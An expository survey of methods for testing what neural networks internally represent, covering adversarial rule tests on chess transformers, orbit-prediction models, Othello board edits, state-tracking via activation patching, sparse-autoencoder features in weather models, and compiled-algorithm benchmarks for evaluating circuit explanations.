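M is the model's predicted probability. The attack succeeds if the model's top reply breaks the rules. Balogh and Jelasity also tried weaker attackers, including one that moved at random and one that picked moves to maximise the errors of a board probe.

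They trained 24 transformers on six collections of games, with four training objectives for each, and played 1,000 games against every model. None was sound. These are results for models trained in the ordinary way, to predict the next token:

| Training games | Legal moves in test games | Failures against random moves | Failures against the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 96.3% | 95% | 99.6% |
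| 10 million random games | 99.9% | 67% | 97% |
| 16 million human games | 99.9% | 11% | about 39% |
| The same model, after 60 random opening moves | – | 50% | 86% |

The model trained on human games failed much less often until the experimenters moved it away from familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that its good moves tend to lead the game back to familiar kinds of positions. If so, its low failure rate reflects its style of play more than its grasp of the rules.

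Some of these failures disprove soundness but may have little to do with chess. An attack also succeeds if the model wrongly predicts that the game is over, and such predictions made up slightly more than half of the strongest attack's successes against the model trained on 10 million random games. In the human collection, 70% of games ended early, usually because someone resigned, so a model that stops before checkmate may be copying its data correctly. Models trained to predict the full set of legal moves often failed only after a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. Transformers of this design learn a separate code for each place in the sequence, and training never reached the later places.

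In a more revealing experiment, Balogh and Jelasity trained a board probe together with the model. For the version trained on 10 million random games, the probe read the board almost perfectly in test games, yet the strongest attack still beat the model 98% of the time. Only 5% of the illegal moves that the model made against the attacker targeting the probe would have been legal on the board that the probe read out. The final layer therefore held enough information to reject nearly all of these moves. Earlier layers might still use the board, since the probe looked only at the last one.

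An attack that finds no errors is much weaker evidence than one that finds an error. With no failures in 1,000 games, the failure rate is probably below about 0.3%, but only for games that start and continue in the same way. The attacker also looks just one reply ahead, so it can miss a trap that takes several moves to set up. The attack on the board probe beat the human-trained model in only about 6% of games, so anyone relying on that attack alone would have badly overestimated the model.

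Perfect soundness wouldn't establish that a model tracks the state. In the corridor, a model can always undo the last move. If the walker has just gone right, going left must be legal. This model never makes an illegal move in a corridor of any length, yet it does so without tracking which cell the walker is in.

### Which state does the model extrapolate from?

A year after the taxi study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, adapted trained models to small new tasks and looked at how the models generalised. They call this an inductive bias probe, although it does not read anything from the hidden states.

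For a corridor, the experimenter gives each cell a random label, 0 or 1. They show the model 100 walks, each with the label of the cell where it ends, and fine-tune the model, meaning that they continue its training briefly on this new task. Then they ask for labels for other walks. A model that generalises from position should give the same answer for any two walks that end in the same cell. The experimenter repeats this with 100 sets of random labels and computes two scores:

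R-IB = P( same answer | same state )

D-IB = 1 − P( same answer | different states )

Both scores are then rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. No single set of labels is correct, so the scores measure only whether the answers follow the state.

In a five-cell corridor where the walker could also stand still, every network's top prediction was always a legal move. On the new tasks, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same cell alike and 0.68 for telling different cells apart, while an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer had the most trouble distinguishing cells that allow the same next moves, as does a model that lumps cells 2 and 3 together. In Othello, networks were also more likely to confuse two boards with the same legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still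 produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

The Othello scores are hard to interpret, though, because they don't reflect something useful that the trained transformer had clearly learned about the board. It scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained one, fine-tuned on the same small tasks, scored 0.71 and 0.84. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that learning Othello made the network slightly worse at using the board. But when the researchers trained both networks to predict which colour had more pieces, the one already trained on Othello reached 96% accuracy and the other 75%.

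### Good orbits and bad forces

The best-known experiment in the same paper concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, using only the positions of the planets and their star at regular intervals. It predicted new orbits extremely well, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

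F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of planet and star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces. The predicted forces were poor, often pointing in the wrong direction.

To find out what law the predictions followed, they fine-tuned the transformer on thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of predictions and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. Two were

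F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

A simple comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same search to Newton's law all five times.

This is good evidence that the transformer's force predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence for the more striking claim that the transformer behaves as if it applies a different law to each sample. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, so a single function produced all the predictions. The formulas also look like failed fits. Whatever the mass, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) stays between 0.54 and 1, whereas the planets' masses alone vary by a factor of up to 10,000. A search that returns such a flat expression has probably found no pattern in the predictions.

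The task was also harder for the transformer than for the comparison model. In these simulations, a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so it can't be inferred from the positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The search then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong, so the missing masses can't fully explain the error.

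In a smaller version of the experiment, three leading language models from 2025 received 10 of 450 force values and had to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so a model could have learned Newton's law and still not recognized that it applied.

### A hundred steps or two

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that details of the set-up kept the transformer from learning about forces. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random starting code, so neighbouring bins were initially as unrelated as bins at opposite ends of the solar system. In the released network, Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover a bin's position from its code with an R² of only 0.86. A network with positions encoded this imprecisely can't easily compute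 a distance, let alone its inverse square.

When continuous coordinates replaced the bins, small errors built up quickly as the network ran on its own output, and some planets fell into the star or flew away. Adding noise to the input positions during training largely fixed this. The network then predicted orbits better than any version with bins, but it still didn't represent force precisely.

The last change was to limit how many past positions the network could use. If Δ is the time between observations, the next position is approximately

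r(t+Δ) ≈ 2 r(t) − r(t−Δ) − Δ² GM r(t) / |r(t)|³

where r is now the planet's position relative to the star and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the third is the pull of gravity. Two positions are therefore enough, provided the network computes something like the force. With a hundred positions, it can instead work out the shape of the ellipse and continue along it.

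Liu and colleagues trained networks with different limits and probed them for both kinds of quantity:

| Positions available | Probe R² for force | Probe R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The change between these extremes was gradual. The networks with longer histories also made more accurate long-range predictions, so anyone choosing the network with the lowest error would have picked the Keplerian one.

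The results don't fully support the labels. In this dataset the star's mass never changes, so force depends only on the planet's current position, which every network receives as input. Two successive positions also give the velocity, and position and velocity together determine the ellipse, so either network could in principle compute either set of quantities. The probes show a real difference between the networks in which quantities are easier to read out with a linear formula, but they don't establish which quantities the networks use to predict. Liu and colleagues report no probe scores for an untrained network. They also don't repeat the fine-tuning experiment, so it is unclear whether their Newtonian network would have passed it.

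### Is an ellipse the wrong reason?

For a single planet and a star of fixed mass, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law give exactly the same orbits. Vafa and colleagues generated their data by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on a known ellipse at any time, and left out the planets' pull on each other. A network that fits ellipses would be closer to that program than a network that computes forces. It seems odd to say that such a network is right for the wrong reason when the reference mechanism is the program that made the data.

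Fitting an ellipse is the wrong reason for a model to be right if someone wants to use it on orbits that get disturbed. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit gets a sudden push that raises its speed by 10%. Under Newton's law, it moves onto an ellipse whose long axis is 27% longer than the old diameter, and each orbit takes 42% longer. A two-step Newtonian network needs only the first two positions after the push to predict the new path. A network that fits one ellipse to the last hundred positions would mix points from before and after the push, so its predictions should stay wrong for much longer. Testing networks with such a push would distinguish the two descriptions better than another probe, because the result depends on how the networks predict.

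It would also be fairer than asking for forces. Kepler predicted orbits without a formula for force, so a network could have a coherent model of orbits and still fail to give the forces.

### What fine-tuning can reveal

Vafa and colleagues reasonably argue for testing models by adapting them, because developers often fine-tune general-purpose models for new tasks. If a model trained on orbits can't learn about forces from a modest number of examples, a physicist has little reason to expect it to help with other problems in mechanics.

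But fine-tuning changes the network, so the experiment measures the original computation and the new learning together. A network might track the board perfectly in a form that a few training steps can't connect to a new output. Another might predict moves without using the board, then learn to track it during fine-tuning. The scores also depend on the amount of new data. With 10 examples, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 for treating the same board alike and 0.36 for telling boards apart. Starting from the same network, it scored 0.58 and 0.85 with 500 examples.

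A poor result is therefore good evidence that a model's knowledge won't transfer easily to a particular task, but weak evidence about how it makes its original predictions. A more direct way to study those predictions is to edit the board state inside an Othello model, without changing its weights, and see whether its next move changes.

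## Changing activations inside trained networks

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information a probe finds by editing the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. For example, they can change the numbers that seem to encode the colour of one Othello disc. If the network uses the encoded board, its predictions should change to moves that are legal on the edited board; otherwise, they should stay the same.

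### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation means removing a component, usually by setting its activations to zero, and measuring how much worse the predictions get. The result can mislead if the component never varies. Suppose a network computes 3a + b, and a is 10 for every input. Setting a to zero shifts every output by 30, although a carries no information about the input. Replacing a with its average value changes nothing, so it helps to try both replacements. Researchers also need to ablate a similar component elsewhere for comparison, because many parts of a network can raise its error when damaged. A component may matter even if ablating it has little effect, since later layers sometimes compensate for its absence.

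Activation patching copies in activations from another run instead. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, start with a "clean" input and a "corrupted" one that differs in a single respect. They run the network on the corrupted input, replace some of its activations with those from the clean run, and measure how far the prediction moves back:

NLD = ( LD(patched) − LD(corrupted) ) / ( LD(clean) − LD(corrupted) )

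The logit difference (LD) is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, the normalized logit difference (NLD) is 0.75, meaning the patch closed three quarters of the gap between the two runs. A useful control is a patch between two inputs that differ only in something irrelevant, which should not change the answer.

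Steering adds a chosen direction, multiplied by a strength α, to the hidden state, as in the earlier example of adding soil water. A large enough change in almost any direction will affect the output somehow, so the experimenter should compare steering with a change of the same size in a random direction. The experimenter should also fix α before seeing the results.

### Editing an Othello board

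The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games of Othello, each written as a list of squares. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. It couldn't have simply memorised games, because a second network, trained without the quarter of possible games that start with one particular opening move out of four, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

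A linear probe that classified squares as black, white or empty was wrong at least 20% of the time. A probe that was itself a small neural network had an error of 1.7% at the best layer of the trained Othello network, compared with about 26% on an untrained one.

To edit the board, they ran the probe's training procedure in reverse. Instead of adjusting the probe to fit the activations, they adjusted the activations x until the probe reported the board they wanted:

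x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the mismatch between the probe's reading and the new board, which differed from the old one by one square. The researchers repeated the edit in each of the last five layers, because later layers use the earlier moves again and can partly restore the old board.

The test compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves, counting both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Changing the activations cut the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. Each wrong move counts twice because it displaces a right one, so the edited network made about one mistake in every 17 positions. The edits worked even better on boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06 even though the network can't have memorised the right moves.

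Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probe had failed. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white. If a stored number is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", the disc's colour is that number multiplied by another that changes sign every turn, and a linear probe can't multiply the two. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, while those for colours reached at most 75%.

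Adding vectors to the model's activations was then enough to edit the board. Adding the "mine" direction at every layer changed an opponent's disc into the player's own and reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

Both studies compare their edits with no edit, not with a random edit of the same size. The lack of a random control matters less than usual here, because a random edit might ruin the predictions but would almost never produce the correct legal moves for a board chosen in advance. Producing those moves is therefore strong evidence that the network uses the encoded board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later reported that seven language models trained on Othello also learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy.

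The board doesn't fully explain how the network finds legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had all the legal moves right before the layer where a probe could first read the full board. This became more common towards the end, when most empty squares are legal moves and a simpler rule might be enough. Board edits still worked in late games, with 0.112 errors, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves.

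The edits also don't show that the network updates the board as a player would. The network does encode which discs have just been flipped, and removing that signal changes its predictions. But a game can last 60 moves, and the network's eight layers can't work through them one at a time.

### Following a long series of shuffles

Li, Guo and Andreas studied how language models can keep track of many changes with only a few layers. Their models read 100 instructions for reordering three or five objects and had to give the order after each instruction. In principle, many other tasks, such as simulating a finite automaton, can be rewritten as shuffling five objects.

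They first worked out what observable signs each of four possible algorithms would produce. In the table, a₀ is the first instruction, l is the layer and T is the length of the sequence. For the patching test, they changed only a₀ in the corrupted input, then restored the clean activations at one layer for every position up to a chosen one.

| Algorithm | Method | Share of states a probe can read at layer l | Effect of patching |
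|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Apply one instruction per layer | l/T | The opening stretch that no longer matters grows by one position per layer |
| Parallel | Compute all states in a fixed number of layers | All, after those layers | Any patched stretch matters up to a certain layer, and none does after it |
| Associative | Combine neighbouring instructions, then pairs, then fours | 2ˡ/T | The stretch that no longer matters roughly doubles with each layer |
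| Parity-associative | Find the parity early, then work out the rest associatively | 2ˡ/T, but parity much earlier | A mixture of the parallel and associative patterns |

The associative method works because (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃) gives the same result as applying the four instructions in order. Seven rounds of doubling cover 128 instructions, while the sequential method would need about 100 layers. An order's parity is whether producing it takes an odd or even number of two-object swaps. Parity is easy to compute because the network only has to count the instructions that are themselves odd.

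Every model that could be classified matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, and the probes always agreed with the patching. The same model could learn either algorithm depending only on the order of its training data. Only the parity-associative models had attention heads (the components that pick out earlier positions) that focused on odd instructions. Models trained first to predict parity reliably learned the parity-associative algorithm.

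Neither algorithm moves the objects one step at a time, as the person in the problem does. The associative method still gives the correct answer for any sequence it has enough layers to cover, so a model can use a different mechanism and still be right. Both kinds of model could be almost perfect up to a certain length and then fail abruptly. The associative models generally handled longer sequences. Beyond a certain length, the parity-associative models still got the parity right but not the order.

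Li, Guo and Andreas call their signatures necessary but not sufficient, since a different algorithm might produce the same patterns. Their experiment is much better at ruling out the sequential and parallel methods than at proving that a model runs one of the others exactly as written. A flexible enough search can match one network to several algorithms.

### Finding directions with sparse autoencoders

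In Othello and the shuffling task, the researchers knew which quantities to look for. Nobody has a similar list for a weather model, and its individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder searches for more useful directions without labels. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each hidden state v from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

v ≈ b + Σ α(j) d(j), with at most k of the α(j) above zero

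Each direction d(j) is a feature, α(j) is its activation, and b is a constant. Keeping k small forces the autoencoder to describe each state with only a few features, in the hope that each feature will correspond to something recognisable.

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) applied this method to GraphCast. The model covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 points, stores 512 numbers at each point, and passes information between points through 16 layers. They trained autoencoders on the layer 8 states for 40 years of ERA5 weather. The autoencoder they used most had 4,096 features, with at most 32 active at any point.

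One feature was active mainly where there was a tropical cyclone. Its F1 score was 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. F1 is high only if a detector finds most cyclones and raises few false alarms. The advantage was smaller for atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, where a single neuron reached 0.30.

Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast never receives as an input. But a shared yearly cycle could explain much of the match, as with the LSTM's snow cells. Autoencoders trained on an untrained GraphCast also found features with daily and yearly rhythms, although most of those features marked particular regions.

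The dictionary also depends on the training run. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on layer 8 that differed only in their random starting values. The best cyclone feature scored between 0.35 and 0.51, and its lead over the runner-up ranged from 0.03 to 0.31. In every run, information about a storm's position and pressure pattern was spread over several features, but those features differed between runs. The autoencoder's design matters too. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, studied another weather model, SONNY, and found a feature for a European heatwave only after giving the autoencoder a more flexible encoder. Steering single features in SONNY shifted temperature forecasts by up to 3 °C. Features are therefore useful for experiments, but it would be a mistake to treat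 them as fixed parts of the model.

### Steering a hurricane

MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied the cyclone feature's activation by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 while GraphCast forecast Hurricane Ida of 2021. They repeated the change at every six-hour step of the ten-day forecast. The storm was stronger at higher factors but followed roughly the same path. At the highest factor, it grew out of control and became unphysical.

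They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed a balance that should hold approximately around a cyclone's eye:

g dZ/dr = v²/r + f v

Z is the height of a pressure surface, r is the distance from the eye, v is the speed of the wind around it, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. At moderate factors, wind and pressure changed together as the equation requires. GraphCast's output therefore stayed realistic, but this doesn't show that the feature contains the physics of a cyclone. As MacMillan and Ouellette point out, the later layers may have repaired an unbalanced state.

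### A feature with no weather in it

Gu and Last used the same autoencoder to test whether a feature needs a physical meaning to matter. Some features are "grid-locked", meaning they stay active at the same mesh points whatever the weather. To identify them, Gu and Last shifted the whole atmosphere east or west by five different angles and checked whether each feature's pattern moved with the weather. Six features clearly stayed put.

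They set each of these grid-locked features to zero during two-day forecasts from six dates in 2020. Removing one raised the global error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface by 1.50 m, or 19%. Removing a feature that covered a similar area but was tied to land had almost no effect. Removing the other grid-locked features mostly raised the error less, especially when they covered small areas.

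A feature clearly doesn't need a physical meaning to be causally important, but what this feature does is less clear. Because it hardly responds to the weather, it may resemble the constant a in 3a + b, a fixed quantity that later layers rely on. The land-locked feature partly controls for this because its pattern is also fixed, but Gu and Last matched features by area and mesh connections, not by strength of activation. Replacing the feature with its average at each mesh point would show whether its small variations carry any information. Gu and Last suggest that grid-locked features might help carry local signals around the globe, but in a preliminary test, removing one of them barely changed the effects of amplifying a storm feature.

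### Turning storms down and up

The second half of the same study concerns features with physical labels. Gu and Last labelled a feature by the weather variable that was most unusual where the feature was active. One was associated with convection (rising moist air) and another with vorticity, the rotation of the wind near the surface. They then changed each feature within 1,500 km of seven rapidly strengthening cyclones:

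f′ = f + (α − 1) · max(f − f_normal, 0)

Here f is the feature's activation and f_normal is its usual level at the same place and season when there is no storm. Setting α to 0 removes everything above the usual level, setting it to 1 changes nothing, and higher values amplify the excess.

Resetting the convection feature to its usual level reduced the forecast fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa, and resetting the vorticity feature reduced it by 3.0 hPa. For control features that are active about equally often around the world, the median reduction was below 0.1 hPa.

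The control features were too weak to make that contrast decisive. Inside the storms, they were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so resetting them changed very little. If a control feature had the same effect per unit of activation as the convection feature, resetting it would remove about 2% of 2.5 hPa, or 0.05 hPa, which is also below 0.1 hPa. The experiment shows that the forecast depends on the two labelled features, but not that they matter more than any other feature that is equally active inside a storm. Gu and Last also ran random pushes matched in size, but only for a group of convection features, and the 0.1 hPa figure doesn't come from those runs.

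GraphCast usually makes such storms too weak, so Gu and Last also tried amplifying the features. The table gives the error in central pressure, measured against ERA5, for the convection feature.

| Storm | Unmodified error (hPa) | Best α | Error at best α | Error at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 2.5 | 2.59 | 4.06 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 3 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 1.5 | 2.37 | 16.10 |
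| Goni | 4.71 | 3 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 9.58 |
| Patricia | 6.56 | 2.5 | 6.44 | 6.51 |
| Wilma | 11.37 | 3 | 8.94 | 8.94 |

When the best strength was chosen for each storm afterwards, the median reduction in error was 51%, but a forecaster couldn't know that strength in advance. Choosing this way can never increase the error, even for a useless feature, because one option is to leave the forecast unchanged. When Gu and Last instead chose the strength for each storm using the other six storms, the median error was 7.43 hPa, worse than the 6.40 hPa of the unmodified forecasts.

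The vorticity feature passed this fairer test. Choosing α from the other six storms always gave 3, the highest value tried, and the median error fell from 6.5 to 2.5 hPa. A simple statistical correction, which adds the average shortfall of the other six forecasts to the predicted pressure, did slightly better, with a median error of 2.3 hPa. But it changes only that one number, whereas amplification changes the whole simulated storm. These errors are all measured against ERA5, in which the same storms are far too weak.

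The reduction in error is weak evidence about mechanism. If GraphCast makes nearly all of these storms too weak, anything that strengthens them will reduce the error. Gu and Last acknowledge that the labels don't prove that GraphCast represents convection or vorticity, because the labels rest on a statistical association. Rising air, moisture, rotation and low pressure occur together inside a cyclone, so a feature for general storm strength could receive either label. A better test of the convection label would amplify the feature and check whether rising motion increases and the air above the storm warms before the pressure falls. Amplifying a general strength feature might change all three at once.

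### Unnatural activations

An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this can happen even when every copied number comes from a natural state. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. A patch that takes the first number from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), both on the disc's edge, gives (r, r), which is outside the disc at about 1.41r from the origin. They also found that three common methods shift states away from the natural ones, including replacing a hidden state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it.

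Some of these shifts are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state by a table of weights W, and the shift v satisfies Wv = 0, the layer's output stays the same. Other shifts can switch on a part of the network that normally does nothing. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, x − 10), and x never exceeds 8 on real data. Steering x to 12 makes the unit output 2. If this output happens to push the answer in the expected direction, the researcher will take it as confirmation of a mechanism that the network never uses.

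To find out whether researchers could notice when an intervention relies on such dormant pathways, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted them in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions had relied on them. An edited state's distance from natural states did not work as a warning sign. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce states closer to natural ones than genuine successes did. The two simplest distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

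A check on later neurons did better. Liu and Chen forced each later neuron to stay within its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

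Methods that search for the most effective direction are especially vulnerable to this problem. When detectable pathways were present, 81–100% of one such method's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on them. Adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut this share to under 5%, but Liu and Chen tested the penalty only on GPT-2, the smallest model.

These pathways were artificial, so they can't show how common the problem is. In the original models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended on out-of-range activity. This is reassuring about simple patching, but the same check detected at most 2.6% of planted cases where only the combination was unnatural.

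The Othello edits are less vulnerable to this objection, because an accidental pathway would have to produce the right legal moves for hundreds of different boards. The GraphCast results are more vulnerable, because the only prediction was that the storm would become stronger or weaker. Tripling a feature's excess may well push it outside its natural range. Resetting it to its usual level keeps it within that range but can still create an unnatural combination, such as a calm-weather level of convection in the middle of a hurricane. Current checks tend to miss such combinations.

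## Networks built to contain a known algorithm

Liu and Chen could tell which interventions gave misleading results because they had built in the misleading pathways themselves. Other researchers build a whole algorithm into a network, so they can test methods that explain networks by checking the explanations against it. Ordinary trained networks don't come with a known algorithm to check against, so a wrong explanation can look as good as a right one.

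Most of these tests concern circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections proposed as the cause of one behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, divides the work into finding a circuit, evaluating it, and using it for tasks such as shrinking or editing the model. The usual evaluation is a faithfulness score, which measures how well the circuit reproduces the network's output after researchers replace the signals from the rest of the network.

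### Circuits worked out by hand

Researchers used to judge circuit-finding methods mainly by whether they recovered circuits that people had worked out by hand. A popular example is the circuit that GPT-2, an early language model, uses to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna". This task is called indirect object identification.

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) checked that circuit by replacing the activations of one component at a time with those from another sentence. This changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average for components inside the circuit and 0.9% for those outside it. Some outside components mattered more than some inside ones. Replacing the activations of one component in the first layer changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but the original analysis had not studied that component, so it had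 no clear label. If a method disagrees with a circuit like this used as an answer key, it is hard to know which is wrong.

### From a program to a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights, without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that changes each position separately becomes a feed-forward layer, a small network that runs at every position. An operation that moves information between positions becomes an attention head.

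One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". With simpler names for the variables, its three lines are:

```
is_x     = (token == "x")
so_far   = select(position, position, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

The compiler lists the operations and works out every value that each variable can take. It then translates each operation into a ready-made block of weights and orders the blocks so that each comes after those it depends on. The resulting transformer stores 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, including the token and its position, and the other two hold `is_x` and `fraction`.

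The feed-forward layer carries out the first line by writing a 1 into `is_x` wherever the token is "x". An attention head carries out the other two. For each position, it gives a score of 100 to that position and all earlier ones, and 0 to later ones. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the scores, so later positions get almost no weight and the rest share it equally. The head then averages `is_x` with these weights and writes the result into `fraction`. For the input "x a c x", the numbers are:

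| Position | Token | `is_x` | Attention weights | `fraction` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 |

Even this tiny network can expose a method that doesn't distinguish information the network stores from information it uses. The input numbers record whether a token is "x" and stay in memory to the end, so a probe for "x" would succeed at every layer. But after the feed-forward layer has run, the rest of the network uses only the copy in `is_x`. Erasing the original at that point wouldn't change the fractions, while erasing `is_x` would turn them all into zero.

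### Why compiled weights are unlike trained ones

Most weights in a compiled network are exactly zero, and each variable keeps its own activations through every layer, even when no later layer needs it. Trained networks tend to pack many variables into shared directions. A method that examines one activation at a time could therefore do well on a compiled network and fail on a trained one. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks a minimum bar.

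They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training a compression of the stored numbers. The counting network worked about as well with 6 numbers per position as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layer outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 means identical. The original had a separate slot for each place a number could move to. The compressed version seems to have used a single number whose size gave the place, even though the training penalised any difference in the layer outputs. The answer key no longer described the network exactly, although one could argue that only the encoding had changed and the algorithm was still the same.

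Writing RASP programs is slow, so Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) collected 121 of them, with their compiled transformers, in *TracrBench*. A GPT-4 model wrote 49 of the programs correctly, and the researchers wrote the rest. They checked each program against an ordinary Python version on 1,000 inputs, then the compiled transformer on the same inputs. They recommend using the collection to test methods but not to develop them, because the compiled weights are so unlike trained ones.

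### Training a network to follow the program

InterpBench, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, has 86 small transformers intended to combine a known algorithm with realistic weights. For 85 of them, the reference algorithm is a compiled program. The last follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

They first match each part of the program to a component of a new, untrained transformer, and leave some components unmatched. Training then uses pairs of inputs, a base b and a source s, and three loss terms:

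interchange loss = mismatch( program on b with one variable taken from s, network on b with the matching component taken from s )

strictness loss = mismatch( correct output for b, network on b with an unmatched component taken from s )

behaviour loss = mismatch( correct output for b, network on b )

On the base input "x a c x", the counting program outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. If `is_x` takes its value from the source input "a a c a", the program outputs 0 at every position. The interchange loss trains the network to do the same when the component matched to `is_x` takes its value from the source. The strictness loss trains the network to keep the base output when an unmatched component takes its value from the source.

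The interchange loss comes from an earlier method. Gupta and colleagues added the strictness loss because the interchange loss can miss unmatched components that affect the output. Suppose two such components add 5x and −5x to the output. They cancel, so the output is correct, and the interchange loss never involves replacing either one. Replacing only one would show that they still affect the output. For later models, the team replaced a random half of the unmatched components at once to prevent untouched ones from acting as backups.

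In the 16 networks that InterpBench studies most closely, when a component matched no part of the known algorithm, replacing its value with the one from another input almost never changed the output. The weights also look much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than compiled weights do. On a measure of how far a layer's weights are from ordinarily trained ones, the compiled version of the counting network scored 6.87 and the InterpBench version 0.16.

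The key is less reliable if researchers set components to zero. In one network, doing this to a typical unmatched component changed the output on 75% of inputs. The strictness loss stops these components from carrying information about the input, but they can still supply a constant that other parts rely on. Even the true circuit can do badly under a standard test that replaces many components at once. When the team set everything outside the counting circuit to its average value, practically none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the correct fraction, and 84% stayed within 0.25.

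### Worse circuits with higher scores

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether a faithfulness score can pick the better of two circuits. Their main score is

F = − average over prompts of Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

where p(y) is the probability that the intact model gives to answer y, and q(y) is the probability it gets when only the circuit runs normally. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so a higher F is better.

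To decide which circuit was better, they measured held-out behaviour, Q, which is the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model, even when that answer is wrong. For one task, which involved completing a year, they counted whether the answer was a later year. When measuring Q, they always replaced the signals outside the circuit with signals from other prompts, a method called resampling. When measuring F, they tried resampling, average values and zeros. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the lower Q had the higher F.

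Geng and colleagues used 14 tasks, ten of them from InterpBench. The other four were language-model tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had published: identifying indirect objects, comparing years, completing Python documentation and predicting acronyms. Larger circuits preserve more behaviour, so the team compared only circuits of equal size.

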